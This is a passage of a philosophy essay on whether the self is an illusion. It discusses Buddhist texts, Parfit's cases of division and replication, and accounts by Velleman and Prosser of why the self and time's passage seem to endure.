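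The Personalist objects that one consciousness then sees the cake and another remembers it. If that is possible, Yajñadatta should be able to remember what Devadatta saw. Vasubandhu replies that the moments of one stream are related as cause and effect, and the two men's minds are not. But people do affect one another's minds. If the woman has described the cake to her daughter, the party is among the causes of the daughter's mental picture of the cake. So Vasubandhu needs to require that the causes run within *one stream*, and to explain what makes it one stream without bringing back an owner. He could answer that a stream is a series in which each state grows directly out of earlier ones, whereas the daughter only heard about the party. How direct the links must be is then partly for us to decide, which is acceptable if the self is a convenient designation but awkward if it is a real owner.

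The Personalist then asks whose memory it is. Vasubandhu asks in return what it means to own something, and they agree on the example of a man called Caitra, who owns a cow because he can put her to work or have her milked. Vasubandhu asks where he should send his memory, as Caitra might send his cow. The Personalist answers that he should send it to the thing remembered, in order to remember it. Vasubandhu objects that he would then have to use his memory to get that same memory. He concludes that Caitra owns the cow only in the sense that his decisions cause changes in her, and that a memory likewise belongs to the states of mind that caused it.

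This account takes away a reason for *inferring* a self, but it doesn't settle whether the experience of remembering presents one.

### What Khemaka still had

In the *Khemaka Suttaɱ*, translated by Bodhi (2000), some elder monks ask the monk Khemaka whether he regards any of the aggregates as self or as belonging to self. He says he doesn't. The elders conclude that he must be an *arahant*, a fully liberated person, but he denies it. He says that "I am" has not yet vanished in him, although he doesn't regard any of the aggregates as "This I am".

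The elders ask Khemaka whether by "I am" he means the body or something apart from it. He compares "I am" to the scent of a lotus, which belongs to the flower rather than to its petals, stalk or pistils. He adds that someone well advanced on the path can still have a "residual conceit", a desire and an underlying tendency "I am", just as a freshly washed cloth smells of lye or cow dung until its owners have kept it in a scented box. These disappear when he contemplates how the aggregates arise and pass away.

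So the text distinguishes the *view* that something is a self from the *I-sense*, the habitual sense of being an "I" that Buddhist texts attribute to all unenlightened people. A note in dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya* makes the same distinction. A monk in training no longer identifies any aggregate as a self, but ignorance still sustains some remaining conceit and desire in him. Only the arahant is free of these too.

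The words for what Khemaka still has are "conceit", "desire" and "tendency", which describe how someone is disposed to feel and react. They count against comparing it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, although the scent of a flower does suggest an appearance. Translations can affect which reading seems right. Bodhi writes that "[the notion]" *I am* has not vanished, but the brackets show that he supplied the noun himself, so the word "notion" is not evidence that what remains is a thought. Another translation, *About Khemaka*, has "obsession" where Bodhi has "underlying tendency".

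### Albahari's two tiers

In *Analytical Buddhism*, Miri Albahari (2006) argues that the self is an illusion but that part of what seems to make it up is real. She describes two tiers. One is unified consciousness, which exists whether or not anyone thinks about it. The other is a stream of thoughts, emotions and perceptions driven by desire. The thoughts help to "think up the self", because the content of this stream combines with consciousness to create the impression of a separate self that thinks them.

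Albahari (2011), in *Nirvana and Ownerless Consciousness*, makes the division more exact by distinguishing two kinds of owner. A *perspectival owner* is the point of view to which a headache or a thought appears. A *personal owner* is a subject who identifies with that point of view, or with being a woman or a skating champion, and so feels bounded and separate from everything else. Albahari thinks the point of view is real but the boundary is constructed. This almost reverses Hume's view that we make up the mind's unity and persistence.

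Most Buddhist philosophers agree with Hume that consciousness is a series of separate moments, and Albahari argues that they have misunderstood their own tradition. If they were right, no moment could include awareness of its own beginning and end, so the change from one to the next could only be noticed in a later moment. But observing is alike in every moment, and only its objects differ, such as something green followed by a crunch and the taste of apple. A meditator could therefore never tell a series of observings from a single continuous one. Albahari adds that the early texts treat the direct experience of liberated people as more authoritative than theory. Since observing must seem unbroken to these people, she concludes that it is unbroken, at least while they are awake.

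The argument loses its force near the end, because if the two possibilities are indistinguishable from the inside, experience favours neither. Failing to notice a break isn't the same as observing that there is none. Albahari also quotes the Burmese meditation master Mahāsi Sayādaw, who says that a practised meditator finds the consciousness of each object dissolving just after the object does. She takes him to mean that consciousness changes direction. Read plainly, though, his statement contradicts her, and it is the kind of testimony from trained experience to which her argument gives special weight.

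The *Anatta-lakkhana Sutta* is a further difficulty for Albahari. In it, the Buddha calls consciousness impermanent and tells the monks to regard "any kind of consciousness whatever", gross or subtle, as not self. Albahari can accept that consciousness isn't self, since the awareness she considers real has no owner. But to accept that it is impermanent, she has to take the Buddha to mean only that its objects keep changing. She concedes that the discourses don't state her position explicitly.

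Albahari's account of the boundary fits the texts better. Khemaka can't point to anything he takes himself to be, yet he still has a sense of being someone. Similarly, what Albahari calls a personal owner can feel like a distinct "me" without being able to observe that "me".

### Illusion or delusion

Albahari calls the bounded self an illusion because it appears to exist in a way it doesn't. She allows the appearance to be perceptual or cognitive, so her definition is broad enough to cover the Müller-Lyer lines, a hallucinated pink elephant and the sense that aliens are watching. Panaïoti (2021), in *Illusion or Delusion?*, explains that Albahari needs this breadth because the sense of self in her 2006 account resembles the belief about aliens. It doesn't come through any of the senses, and nobody can have it without being taken in by it. But almost everyone has it, and she didn't want to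 call something so normal a delusion.

An illusion in Albahari's sense needn't be phenomenal. Her definition would count a sense of danger on a dark street as an illusion if the street were safe, even though one could describe that sense as fear together with a hasty judgement. Albahari does hold that people have a real feeling of being a self and that its content is false, which puts her nearer to Struhl than to Siderits, but her definition doesn't establish this.

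Panaïoti argues that the error Buddhists diagnose is a delusion, and understands delusions as false stories that people tell about themselves to explain something in their experience. In the Capgras delusion, for example, someone recognizes a husband's face but doesn't feel the usual warmth. The experience is strange, but the delusion begins only when the person explains it by concluding that the man is an impostor. On Panaïoti's reading, belief in a self also starts from real experiences: we remember past experiences from the inside, one moment flows into the next, and our experiences seem to be our own. We then explain all this with a story about an enduring owner. We keep believing the story despite arguments against it, and it affects our emotions and makes us greedy and afraid of death. Delusions often work this way, whereas optical illusions don't.

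Panaïoti therefore puts the error in what people conclude from their experience, and thinks that the materials remain when someone sees through the story.

Panaïoti considers an objection from physical injury. If you break your arm falling off a bicycle, the arm distresses you in a different way from the bent wheel, seemingly before you have told yourself any story. Panaïoti points to a story in which the Buddha's cousin tried to crush him with a boulder and injured his foot. The Buddha felt severe pain but no mental distress. If the story is historical, it suggests that pain doesn't require a sense of self. It doesn't show that the distress most people add to the pain comes from a narrative rather than something simpler.

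Albahari argues that the sense of self is too common to be a delusion. Panaïoti replies that Buddhists think most people are unwell in this respect. This describes Buddhist teaching fairly, but it stretches the psychiatric term, since many stubborn and harmful beliefs about oneself would then qualify. Panaïoti accepts this consequence and counts some political convictions as delusions too.

Albahari had changed her mind by 2014. According to Panaïoti, she then held that there is both an illusion of self and a delusion that anchors it, and that the two disappear together. On this view, the delusion is a belief that shows mainly in emotion and behaviour. Panaïoti finds the illusion redundant, because the delusion already explains why people feel like selves.

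Khemaka is a problem for this simpler theory, because a story about an enduring owner has a good deal of content and he has given that content up. He doesn't say that he is the body, or consciousness, or anything apart from them. Panaïoti holds that Khemaka still has a deep-rooted habit of interpreting his experience as evidence for a self. But an interpretation should take the experience *as* something, and Khemaka says he doesn't regard anything as what he is. The habit must have less content than a narrative, and is perhaps only a readiness to feel proud, threatened or possessive.

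The same discourse is also hard to reconcile with a phenomenal illusion like the unequal lines. Khemaka expects the remaining sense of "I" to vanish completely, and it does while he is still talking, for him and for sixty of his listeners. The five monks at Benares also achieve liberation as they hear the arguments about the aggregates. Such endings may be a convention of the genre, but the people who composed them saw nothing strange in a sense of "I" that ends when someone understands the aggregates well enough. Explaining the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, has never made the lines look equal. Panaïoti's diagnosis is the closer of the two to the texts because it treats the error as something people do with their experience, even if "story" is the wrong word for what Khemaka had left.

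Both diagnoses also assume that ordinary people have the sense of self that Buddhists attribute to them. In his book *Losing Ourselves*, Jay Garfield, who interprets Buddhist thought for Western philosophers, uses a thought experiment to show that we do habitually take ourselves to be selves. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people might find the scenario easy to imagine only because someone has coaxed them into it, and that the claim needs a psychological theory supported by independent evidence.

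## Parfit's view that personal identity involves no further fact

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) makes the best-known modern attack on the lasting self, and much of its argument relies on imagined cases. Parfit uses them to bring out what most of us believe about our own survival, then argues that some of these beliefs are false. He accepts that people exist and have experiences, and denies only that personal identity involves a *further fact* beyond physical and psychological continuity.

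Parfit adopts Hume's comparison of the mind to a republic. France exists, but its existence involves only its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Parfit also imagines a club that stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If no rule settles whether this is the old club, someone who knows who met, and when, already knows everything that happened. Parfit then calls "Is it the same club?" an *empty question*, because its possible answers describe the same outcome in different words.

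### How a life holds together

Direct psychological connections can link a person on one day with a person on another. These include remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, and still having a belief, a desire or a character trait. *Psychological connectedness* consists of particular direct connections and comes in degrees. Parfit calls it *strong* if at least half as many connections hold over a day as hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. *Relation R* is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and Parfit argues that any cause qualifies.

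The threshold is less exact than it sounds. Parfit admits in a note that connections can be counted in many ways, and he would give more weight to those that differ between people than to, for example, remembering how to speak English.

An example with invented numbers shows how connectedness differs from continuity. Suppose that nearly everyone has about 1,000 direct connections with the day before, so that 500 are enough for strong connectedness. The woman who remembers her tenth birthday had 1,000 connections with the party when she woke the next morning, and every year since then she has lost a tenth of those that remained. She had about 350 left at twenty and about 120 at thirty, and at fifty she has about 15, including the memory of the candles. She stopped being strongly connected to the girl at the party when she was sixteen. But she has made new memories and plans all along, and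 has always had about 1,000 connections with the day before. This unbroken chain of strongly connected days makes her psychologically continuous with the girl, and she would be even if she lost the last fifteen connections.

This is why identity can't consist in strong connectedness. If the woman is the same person as a certain student, and the student the same person as the girl, then the woman is the same person as the girl. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, but psychological continuity does. This continuity depends on what caused what, unlike felt continuity, so it can link the woman to the girl whether or not the woman feels any connection.

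### The Combined Spectrum

In another of Parfit's cases, surgeons can replace any proportion of your cells with cells that make you more like the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. At one end of the range they do nothing. A little further along, the person who wakes up has lost a few of your memories, has a few that fit Garbo's life, and enjoys acting. At the far end they destroy your brain and body and build a perfect replica of Garbo out of new matter. The argument has four premises:

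1. A person's mental life depends on the state of the brain, so the operations would have these results.
2. The person who wakes up at the near end is you. The person at the far end has no connection with you of any kind, and is not you.
3. Neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and one small psychological change.
4. If "Will that person be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, one of these tiny differences must separate your survival from your death, though nobody could ever find out which.

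Parfit finds it harder to believe in such a borderline than to accept that the question has no answer in the middle of the range, so he concludes that identity can be indeterminate. Performing the operations wouldn't settle the question, because someone who wakes up believing that she is you could be wrong.

Parfit changes body and mind together to rule out two answers about survival. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that you should still dread a future pain even if a surgeon will first wipe out your memories and character. Someone persuaded by this could say that you survive any psychological change, and someone else could say that you survive any replacement of your cells by exact duplicates. Neither answer is available when the person who wakes up is Greta Garbo in both body and mind.

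A believer in souls could reject the first premise and say that the soul would depart at some critical point, taking the memories and character with it. Parfit grants that this is coherent, but surgeons would then find a sudden and complete change of personality, and what we know about brains is evidence against that. The argument is weaker against people who think all vague words, even "heap", have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. They can accept a hidden borderline here without believing in souls, though they would still have to give up the idea that crossing it makes a deep difference.

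### Division

Suppose that you are one of identical triplets. Your body is dying, and so are your siblings' brains. Surgeons divide your brain and transplant one half into each sibling's body. Each person who wakes up seems to remember your life, has your character and believes they are you.

Parfit approaches this through simpler operations. You would survive if surgeons moved your whole brain into another triplet's body. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere, so you would also survive if the surgeons moved half your brain and destroyed the other half. When they move both halves, your relation to each resulting person is the same as in that case. But you can't be both, since they are two people who might one day play tennis without recognizing each other, and nothing could make you one of them rather than the other. He thinks the best description is that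 you are neither.

If identity were what matters in survival, you would then have to regard the operation as nearly as bad as death. Parfit finds this irrational, because your relation to each resulting person contains everything that ordinary survival does. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. He concludes that identity is not what matters. He uses the formula PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity and U is the fact that R holds with only one future person. Your relation to one of the resulting people has nearly the same value whether or not the other also wakes up, so most of the value of identity must come from R. He points out that the case doesn't show that identity can be indeterminate, since the question of who you will be has an answer here.

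Reductionists can't avoid the problem of branching just by choosing a different relation, because physical continuity and the continuity of a stream of consciousness can in principle branch too (Gustafsson 2019). David Lewis tried to defend the importance of identity by holding that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation. Parfit replied that a stage of one of them can still be related to the other in the way that matters for survival without being a stage of that person.

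### Remembering someone else's life

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected to John Locke's attempt to explain identity by memory. One version of his objection is that we can remember only our own experiences, so memory presupposes the identity it is supposed to explain. Parfit answers with a wider concept, *quasi-memory*, which he takes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. You have an accurate quasi-memory if you seem to remember having an experience, *someone* did have it, and that experience caused your apparent memory in the right way. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own past.

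In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a white church across the water in Venice, where she has never been, and lightning that struck its bell tower and the red funnel of a tugboat. Paul remembers the same flash and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit says Jane should conclude that she knows, from the inside, how the lightning looked to Paul. The philosopher Gareth Evans had objected that someone with transferred memories would only be guessing about the past. Parfit agrees that this is true of someone who doesn't know about the transfer, but Jane knows about hers.

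It is less clear whether Jane seems to remember *herself* seeing the lightning. Parfit allows that she may. If she seems to remember a child running towards her, she is apparently part of the scene. But one could also describe the memory without mentioning her, as that of a child running towards the point of view of whoever was looking. Parfit doesn't choose between these descriptions, because he needs only the claim that Jane can have the memory without *believing* "this happened to me". She might vividly seem to remember a tune and not know whether she or Paul had heard it. Something similar may happen in real life, since a patient known as R.B. reported memories of his own past that didn't feel like his.

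Parfit avoids choosing between two descriptions of memory, and the choice matters for the woman who pictures her birthday candles from table height. Her memory may present her as the person who was there. A copy of it in someone else's brain would then misrepresent the past, and might well continue to do so after that person learned the truth. Or the memory may present only candles seen from a certain height, in which case the copy would be accurate. The woman would then be adding "That was me", which is reasonable because nobody has yet had memories from anyone else. Parfit says that our apparent memories come *with* a belief that they are of our own experiences, which fits the second description, but he has no evidence about how they feel. Even the first description would give less than an enduring self, since the memory might identify whose experience it was without showing how that person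 has lasted.

### A relay of selves

Butler may also have meant that in memory we are directly aware of ourselves as lasting subjects. His contemporary Thomas Reid wrote of "that indivisible thing that I call myself", which has thoughts and feelings but is not itself a thought or feeling. Parfit agrees that people have thoughts and aren't thoughts. But he doesn't believe he is aware of any subject separate from his brain, body and experiences, and he assumes other people aren't either. He says the point can't be argued, and his report is no better evidence than Hume's.

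Parfit's main argument would hold even if you were aware of a subject of your experiences, because you would still have to know that it was the same one you had a minute ago. Locke and, a century later, Immanuel Kant both argued that there could be a series of these subjects, with memories passing from one to the next "like a baton in a relay race". Each would inherit everything that its predecessor seemed to remember, including the sense of having been there all along, so the series would feel just like one lasting subject.

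Parfit gives an example that uses people instead of souls. A machine on Earth scans your brain and body without destroying them, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica. Just before the scan you think, "Snow is falling." Several minutes later the replica becomes conscious, seems to remember having just thought this, and goes on, "So it must be cold." He believes that he had both thoughts, but the first was yours. Since you are still on Earth, you and he are different people. His state of mind is exactly what yours would have been if you had gone on to have the second thought.

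So nobody in that state could tell from the experience alone whether one thinker had both thoughts. Parfit concludes that we are aware of, at most, psychological continuity, and that our experiences give us no reason to believe in a separate, lasting subject. He thinks we should reject the idea of such a subject for lack of evidence, as we reject the idea of water nymphs, but he doesn't call it meaningless.

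This argument need not undermine ordinary perception. People take seeing a table as a good reason to believe it is there, even though a perfect hallucination would be just like seeing one. But they can check by touching the table or asking someone else. If memories and character pass from subject to subject without a trace, no check could reveal a handover. Your sense of having lasted would be equally likely with one subject or a thousand, so it isn't evidence for either. Someone might prefer a single subject because it is simpler, but having no separate subject is simpler still.

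Parfit thinks there could have been evidence for a further fact. He imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember being a Celtic warrior and burying a bronze bracelet beside a certain megalith. Archaeologists find the bracelet there, in earth undisturbed for two thousand years. If most people had memories that could be verified like this, we might have to conclude that something other than a brain carries them from life to life. The evidence would come from the bracelet and the lack of any other explanation. The woman's memories needn't feel any different from Jane's memories of Venice.

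According to the relay argument, the last runner in a relay and a single lasting subject would be in the same state. This counts against treating experience as evidence for a further fact, but it leaves open what that state is like. The state might present one self enduring from the first thought to the second, in which case the replica has a phenomenal illusion. Or it might present only two thoughts in close succession, to which the replica adds the belief that he had both. Parfit usually writes about false beliefs, but people who call the self a phenomenal illusion can accept every step of his argument. They also need a similar argument, since they think that experience would present a lasting self even if there were none.

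The argument is a greater threat to anyone who claims to *know* of a lasting self by experiencing it. They could reply that the two states differ because only one involves contact with a lasting subject, but then nobody could tell from the inside which state they were in.

In *Subjects, Experiences, and the Passage of Time*, Pollock (2020) extends Parfit's view by arguing that it is *always* an empty question whether a person persists through change, so we could just as accurately speak of a series of momentary persons. On this account, we mistakenly believe that we experience time as passing because we think about our experience with a faulty concept of ourselves. One could also say that we misdescribe our experience when we believe we feel like a lasting self, though the relay argument alone wouldn't support this.

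### The argument for a simple subject

Martine Nida-Rümelin draws the opposite conclusion from division. In *Transtemporale Identität bewusstseinsfähiger Wesen* (2008), she points out that in ordinary life, someone who says that Antonello was livelier ten years ago assumes that the same experiencing individual existed then and exists now. She argues in *La nature individuelle non-descriptive des êtres conscients* that conscious beings, unlike tables and mountains, have an individual nature that no description captures.

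In Nida-Rümelin's argument from division, as Balog sets it out, you imagine that surgeons are about to divide your brain, and you wonder which of the two resulting people you will be. No physical or psychological fact distinguishes your waking up as one from your waking up as the other. Nida-Rümelin thinks you nevertheless have a "clear and positive" idea of the difference, which you grasp by thinking "I" of one future person and then of the other. Even a convinced reductionist thinks this way. So either the difference is real, or we are all under a deep illusion about ourselves and one another that we can't correct. She finds it more reasonable to accept the difference, and with it a simple subject that is not the body. This subject needn't be a Cartesian soul. Closer to Truth's *Nida-Rümelin's Subject-Body Dualism* describes her as holding that conscious properties emerge from physical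 ones without being reducible to them.

Ludwig (2017) disputes Nida-Rümelin's claim that there is a "factual difference" between the two outcomes, and contends that her argument fails on the three most plausible readings of that phrase. Nida-Rümelin replied that she had meant a fourth reading, which Ludwig finds insufficient.

Balog questions whether the two outcomes are as clearly different as they seem. Because we apply "I" without first checking our bodies or memories, we can apply it to almost anything. You can tell yourself that you might wake up tomorrow as an elephant, or might have been Wittgenstein, but she thinks neither is really conceivable. Your present awareness shows you which present experiences are yours, but it doesn't extend to future ones, so you can think "I" of a future experience without knowing what would make it yours. She suspects that the feeling of clarity comes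 from picturing your experiences running through a tunnel that shuts out everyone else's. (Parfit once pictured his life as a glass tunnel.) The two outcomes look clearly different only to someone who already believes in a simple self, so this apparent difference can't support that belief.

This seems right about the inference. But Balog also says that division should puzzle us, and other people may find the two outcomes clear. Each philosopher offers only her own sense of the case.

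They also disagree about how bad an uncorrectable illusion would be. Balog thinks such illusions are common, and gives the example of objects that still seem solid throughout after we learn that they aren't. For Nida-Rümelin, the illusion would affect perception and emotion as well as theory, and our love for other people and our concern for our own future would lose their point. Richard Swinburne similarly claimed that continuity alone has no value. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, calls this too strong, and Balog agrees. She says that if you became an elephant tomorrow, with the same simple self but no memories and no human mind, she wouldn't have the same reason to care about you.

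The elephant example shows at most that a simple self isn't enough for concern, whereas Nida-Rümelin thinks it is necessary. To argue that it isn't necessary, Balog cites Buddhists, who reject the simple self and still care about people. This shows that people can care about others without believing in a simple self, but not that they have good reason to. Her better argument is that we can describe everything we value in other people and in our own future without mentioning what selves are made of. To answer it, Nida-Rümelin would have to show that the simple self is part of what we value, and not just part of how some people explain what we value.

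### Are the cases too remote?

Some philosophers think these operations can't teach us much. Parfit quotes W. V. Quine's warning against assuming that words have a "logical force" beyond the uses we have needed them for. Nobody has needed the words "same person" for people who split in two, so perhaps there is no correct way to use them in that case.

Parfit replies that these cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not words. He also thinks the most troubling part of division has already happened. After surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres of a few people with severe epilepsy, tests showed each hemisphere could respond to things the other was unaware of. He takes this to mean these patients had two streams of consciousness. Dividing the lower brain may always be impossible, but he points out that we can learn from impossible cases,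 as Einstein did by asking what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light.

This is a good defence of the cases as a way of finding out what people believe, but they are a more doubtful guide to what matters in survival. In *What Matters in Psychological Continuity?*, Greene and Sullivan compare two stories. In the first, by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a treatment would save you from a fatal disease but wipe out your memories and transform your personality, and many people would hesitate to take it. In the second, you are eighteen and have a scholarship to a distant university that will quickly and permanently change your personality, desires and values. Hardly anyone would compare that with dying. Greene and Sullivan think we disown changes that sound bad and identify with changes that sound good, which should make no difference to whether a person persists. The comparison isn't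 perfect, because you keep your memories in the second story, but it suggests that the way someone tells such a story can affect the verdict.

If the remoteness of the division case is a problem for Parfit's verdict, it is at least as much of a problem for Nida-Rümelin, whose argument depends on our grasping that case clearly. Balog says her own grasp weakens as cases move away from the circumstances in which we normally use "I". The relay of souls is less exposed to the objection because it requires only a judgment about whether two histories would feel the same, not a verdict about who survives. Psychological connections can also weaken in ordinary life, so that a woman of fifty has only a few left with the girl she was at ten.

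## The case that experience itself presents a lasting self

Parfit's replica on Mars believes that he had a thought that was really yours. On the phenomenal illusion view, it also appears to him that one self had both thoughts, and it would still appear that way after he learned that a scanner had copied him from you. People report feeling like lasting selves, but these reports can't establish the view because people may be misdescribing their experience. Its defenders have a stronger case when they explain how memory, perception or the brain's representation of the body could produce such an appearance.

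### Velleman's birthday party

In *So It Goes*, Velleman remembers blowing out the candles on his birthday cake in 1957, when he turned five. He pictures the cake as a five-year-old saw it. He then supposes that a stranger, Jane Doe, imagines being the birthday boy. She pictures much the same scene and reports, "I've imagined that I am the birthday boy." The first "I" refers to Jane. But she has imagined the party as the boy experienced it, and in that scene "I am the birthday boy" would be his thought about himself. If the second "I" also referred to Jane, she would have imagined, bizarrely, that she and a small boy she has never met are the same person.

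Velleman thinks "I remember that I was the birthday boy" works the same way. The first "I" refers to the man who is remembering, and the second to whoever had the original experience. The man can call the boy "me" without specifying whom he means, because his mental image comes from the boy's experience, whereas Jane has to stipulate whose place she is imagining. So far nothing in the memory is false, since a boy did see those candles and it was his birthday.

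The problem arises because Velleman, unlike Jane, doesn't distinguish the two subjects and takes both "I"s to refer to himself as he is now. Both subjects are momentary. One is the man only as he is while remembering, the other is the boy only as he was at the cake, and each is complete at his own moment. When Velleman treats them as one, a single subject seems to have been fully present in 1957 and to be fully present today, which is what enduring would mean. Anticipation extends the same subject into the future.

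Velleman accepts that this idea is incoherent, because a subject that exists only at one moment can't also exist at another. He compares it to a film scene in which Woody Allen plays a sperm inside Woody Allen. People normally fill space by having different parts in different places, but in the scene a complete little Woody Allen takes the place of a part.

Velleman also thinks the illusion explains why time seems to pass. The last note of a concert is closer to midnight than the first, as your head is closer to the ceiling than your feet are, but the concert itself doesn't approach midnight. If all of you exists at nine o'clock and all of you exists again at ten, however, then the same thing has been at two distances from midnight, and midnight has come nearer. As a small piece of evidence, Velleman observes that people absorbed in a game or a book lose track of themselves and of time together,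 while boredom makes them aware of both. This may show only that absorbed people have no attention left for either.

### An appearance or a confused thought

Velleman calls the result an illusion and an appearance, but he mostly describes a mistake in thinking. He is "strongly inclined to think" that he remembers the boy being him, and he is tempted to say that all of him was at the party. Someone could make both mistakes even if their memory presented only a cake and candles.

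Jane Doe's case is a problem for the view that the memory itself presents one self at both times. Her image resembles Velleman's, but she isn't fooled. If the image presented its original viewer as identical with the person who now has it, hers should do so too. The difference must come from something besides the image. It could be Velleman's knowledge that the party was his, in which case the error is a judgement, or it could be a feeling that accompanies remembering but not imagining. The patient R.B., whose memories of his own past didn't feel like his, is some evidence for such a feeling. But a feeling that a memory is yours needn't present you as enduring, just as you can recognize your old coat without learning whether coats endure or perdure.

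The best evidence for an appearance of a lasting self is in one of Velleman's footnotes. He admires writers such as Laura Ingalls Wilder, who could describe childhood events as a child took them in. In his own memories, the past seems to have registered on the adult mind he has now. If that is right, his memory misrepresents the past, and the mistake isn't about pronouns. But the mistake is about what his earlier mind was like. A memory could make the boy seem too much like the man without presenting them as numerically identical, let alone as one enduring subject.

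### What memory loss would show

If remembering and anticipating create the appearance of a lasting self, people who lose these abilities should lose the appearance too. *Against Passage Illusionism*, a paper on whether time seems to pass, cites a 2004 study by Addis and Tippett that links losing the sense of a self that extends through time with the deterioration of episodic memory, which is memory of particular events as one lived through them. The paper also cites research that links this deterioration with a weaker subjective sense of time and poorer judgement of how long things last. Velleman should expect both results, since he thinks the lasting self and the passage of time are illusions that come and go together.

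This evidence supports Velleman's view less than it seems to. Someone who has lost "the sense of a temporally extended self" may no longer seem to herself to have been wholly present at past events, as Velleman would predict. But she may instead have lost the ability to tell her life story, or become unsure what kind of person she is. Illnesses that destroy memory often damage other abilities too, so an association between memory loss and a changed sense of self can't show that the memory loss caused the change.

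A more revealing case would be a woman who can't relive a single event but still knows where she went to school and whom she married, as she might know facts about a cousin. If she says "I went to that school", she has a belief about her identity that doesn't depend on reliving anything. If she adds that she *feels* as if she has been here all along, reliving old events can't be sustaining that feeling. Velleman could answer that she still remembers the last few seconds and looks forward to lunch, or that the feeling is a habit left over from before her illness. These replies would protect his theory but give him less reason to assign such a large role to memories like the birthday party.

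Struhl, who thinks episodic memory may be the most important factor in the sense of self, has a related difficulty. He also says that this sense begins in a small child's dealings with parents and other carers, and that episodic memory emerges with it, which is perhaps why nobody remembers being an infant. If episodic memory needs a sense of self to get started, it can't be the original source of that sense. It could still explain why a self that seems to be here now also seems to have been here for years.

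### Prosser on why change looks dynamic

Simon Prosser looks for the appearance of endurance mainly in perception. He accepts the *B-theory* of time, on which events are earlier or later than one another but no present moment moves along the series, and he wants to explain why the world seems otherwise. Prosser, in *Replies to Deng, Lee, and Skow*, defends an argument from his book *Experiencing Time* that runs roughly as follows:

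1. Experience can't present the passage of time, even falsely. When you look at a tomato, its redness causes one particular element of your experience, and that is why this element presents red. No element of experience responds to the passage of time in this selective way.
2. Yet when you watch something change, the change has a dynamic quality that seems to conflict with the B-theory. This quality must present something other than passage.
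3. What it presents is impossible.
4. The impossible content is that the very same object, and not two different parts of it, both has and lacks some property. For this to be the content, the object must seem to endure.

Deng (2017), in *On 'Experiencing time'*, sets out Prosser's reasoning for the third step. For any perceivable fact that might not have held, such as that a ball is on the left, there could be a person who correctly perceived it and to whom the world also looked dynamic. The dynamic quality would be a different element of her experience from the one that presented that fact. Prosser assumes that no two elements of a person's experience at one time present the same thing, so the dynamic quality doesn't present that fact. What it presents must therefore be either necessarily true or impossible, and Prosser sees no plausible way for it to be a necessary truth.

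A leaf that turns from green to red shows how enduring could produce a contradiction. If the leaf perdures, a green temporal part comes before a red one, and nothing is both colours. Prosser thinks our experience attributes both colours to the same whole leaf. In *Temporal metaphysics in z-land*, Prosser (2006) had already suggested that this is because experience doesn't mark the boundaries between a thing's temporal parts, so the same thing seems to exist at different times.

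Deng objects that the third step assumes what Prosser needs to prove. If seeing a change as dynamic is just seeing something in one state and then in another, the dynamic quality isn't a separate element.

The fourth step matters more for the self. Skow (2017), in *Some thoughts on Experiencing Time*, also challenges Prosser's claim that we experience things as enduring. A perduring leaf, like a perduring concert, is still one thing, so experience could present it as lasting without presenting it as enduring. Phillips, in a review of *Experiencing Time*, notes that Prosser makes a similar point himself. When the psychologist Brian Scholl claimed that the visual system represents objects as enduring, Prosser answered that we can say only that it represents them as persisting. Phillips asks why we should say more than that about experience.

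Prosser replies that the mind can represent identity. When you watch the leaf, your mind represents the earlier leaf as *being* the later one, and he doubts that this amounts to representing two stages of one long object. But he grants that failing to represent temporal parts isn't the same as representing that there are none. This concession weakens his earlier explanation, because an experience that doesn't mark the boundaries between temporal parts only fails to represent those parts. He also admits that he may be reading endurance into his experience because he already thinks of things as enduring. He reports that change still seems to him to conflict with the B-theory.

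Other people's reports vary. *Against Passage Illusionism* describes a survey in which about 40% of people strongly agreed that the future seems to be ahead of them and moving towards them. About 11% strongly disagreed, and the rest did neither.

*Against Passage Illusionism* also raises a more general problem for views like Prosser's. A perceptual system comes to represent something partly by responding to it. Our face-detection system sometimes finds a face in a cloud, but it still represents a face because that is the kind of thing it evolved to detect. If nothing endures, no system can have evolved to detect enduring things, so it is hard to see how we came to perceive anything as enduring.

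The paper mentions two cases that suggest a solution. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that our eyes detect how surfaces reflect light, but we see colours as evenly spread, intrinsic properties that the surfaces don't have. Escher's picture *Relativity* combines ordinary staircases into an impossible building. Perhaps the mind similarly combines "here now", "there then" and "the same thing" into something that endures. Prosser would still have to show that this happens in perception rather than in thought.

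### From changing objects to an enduring self

Most of Prosser's argument concerns ordinary objects, such as leaves and tomatoes. The abstract of *Why Does Time Seem to Pass?* (2012) states only that experience of change represents "something enduring". *Against Passage Illusionism* interprets this as an enduring *self*, but Prosser argues for such a self only tentatively, as a separate addition.

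In the *Replies*, Prosser observes that your fingers and toes all feel like parts of you even though they feel as if they are in different places, perhaps because you can control them directly. You can't now move the hand you had yesterday. He cites evidence that we think about time partly as if it were space. If we do, the past stretches of your body may not feel like parts of you, and you will seem to be wholly located in the present. But you remember having the same control at earlier times, so you will also seem to have been wholly located at those times. To be wholly in one place and later wholly in another is to move, so you will think of yourself as moving through time.

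Velleman assumes that we think of ourselves as complete at each moment, and Prosser suggests why we might. But people can fail to feel any past parts without feeling that they have none. On Prosser's account, people come to think of themselves as enduring only by combining what they feel now with memories and a spatial way of thinking about time, and he says he means to include thought as well as perception. He adds that people are often surprised to hear that they might be extended in time. Their surprise is evidence of what they believed, but they would be just as surprised if nothing in their experience bore on the question. *Temporal Dynamism and the Persisting Stable Self* reports a survey test of his and Velleman's explanation that found no support for it.

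### Metzinger's model of the organism

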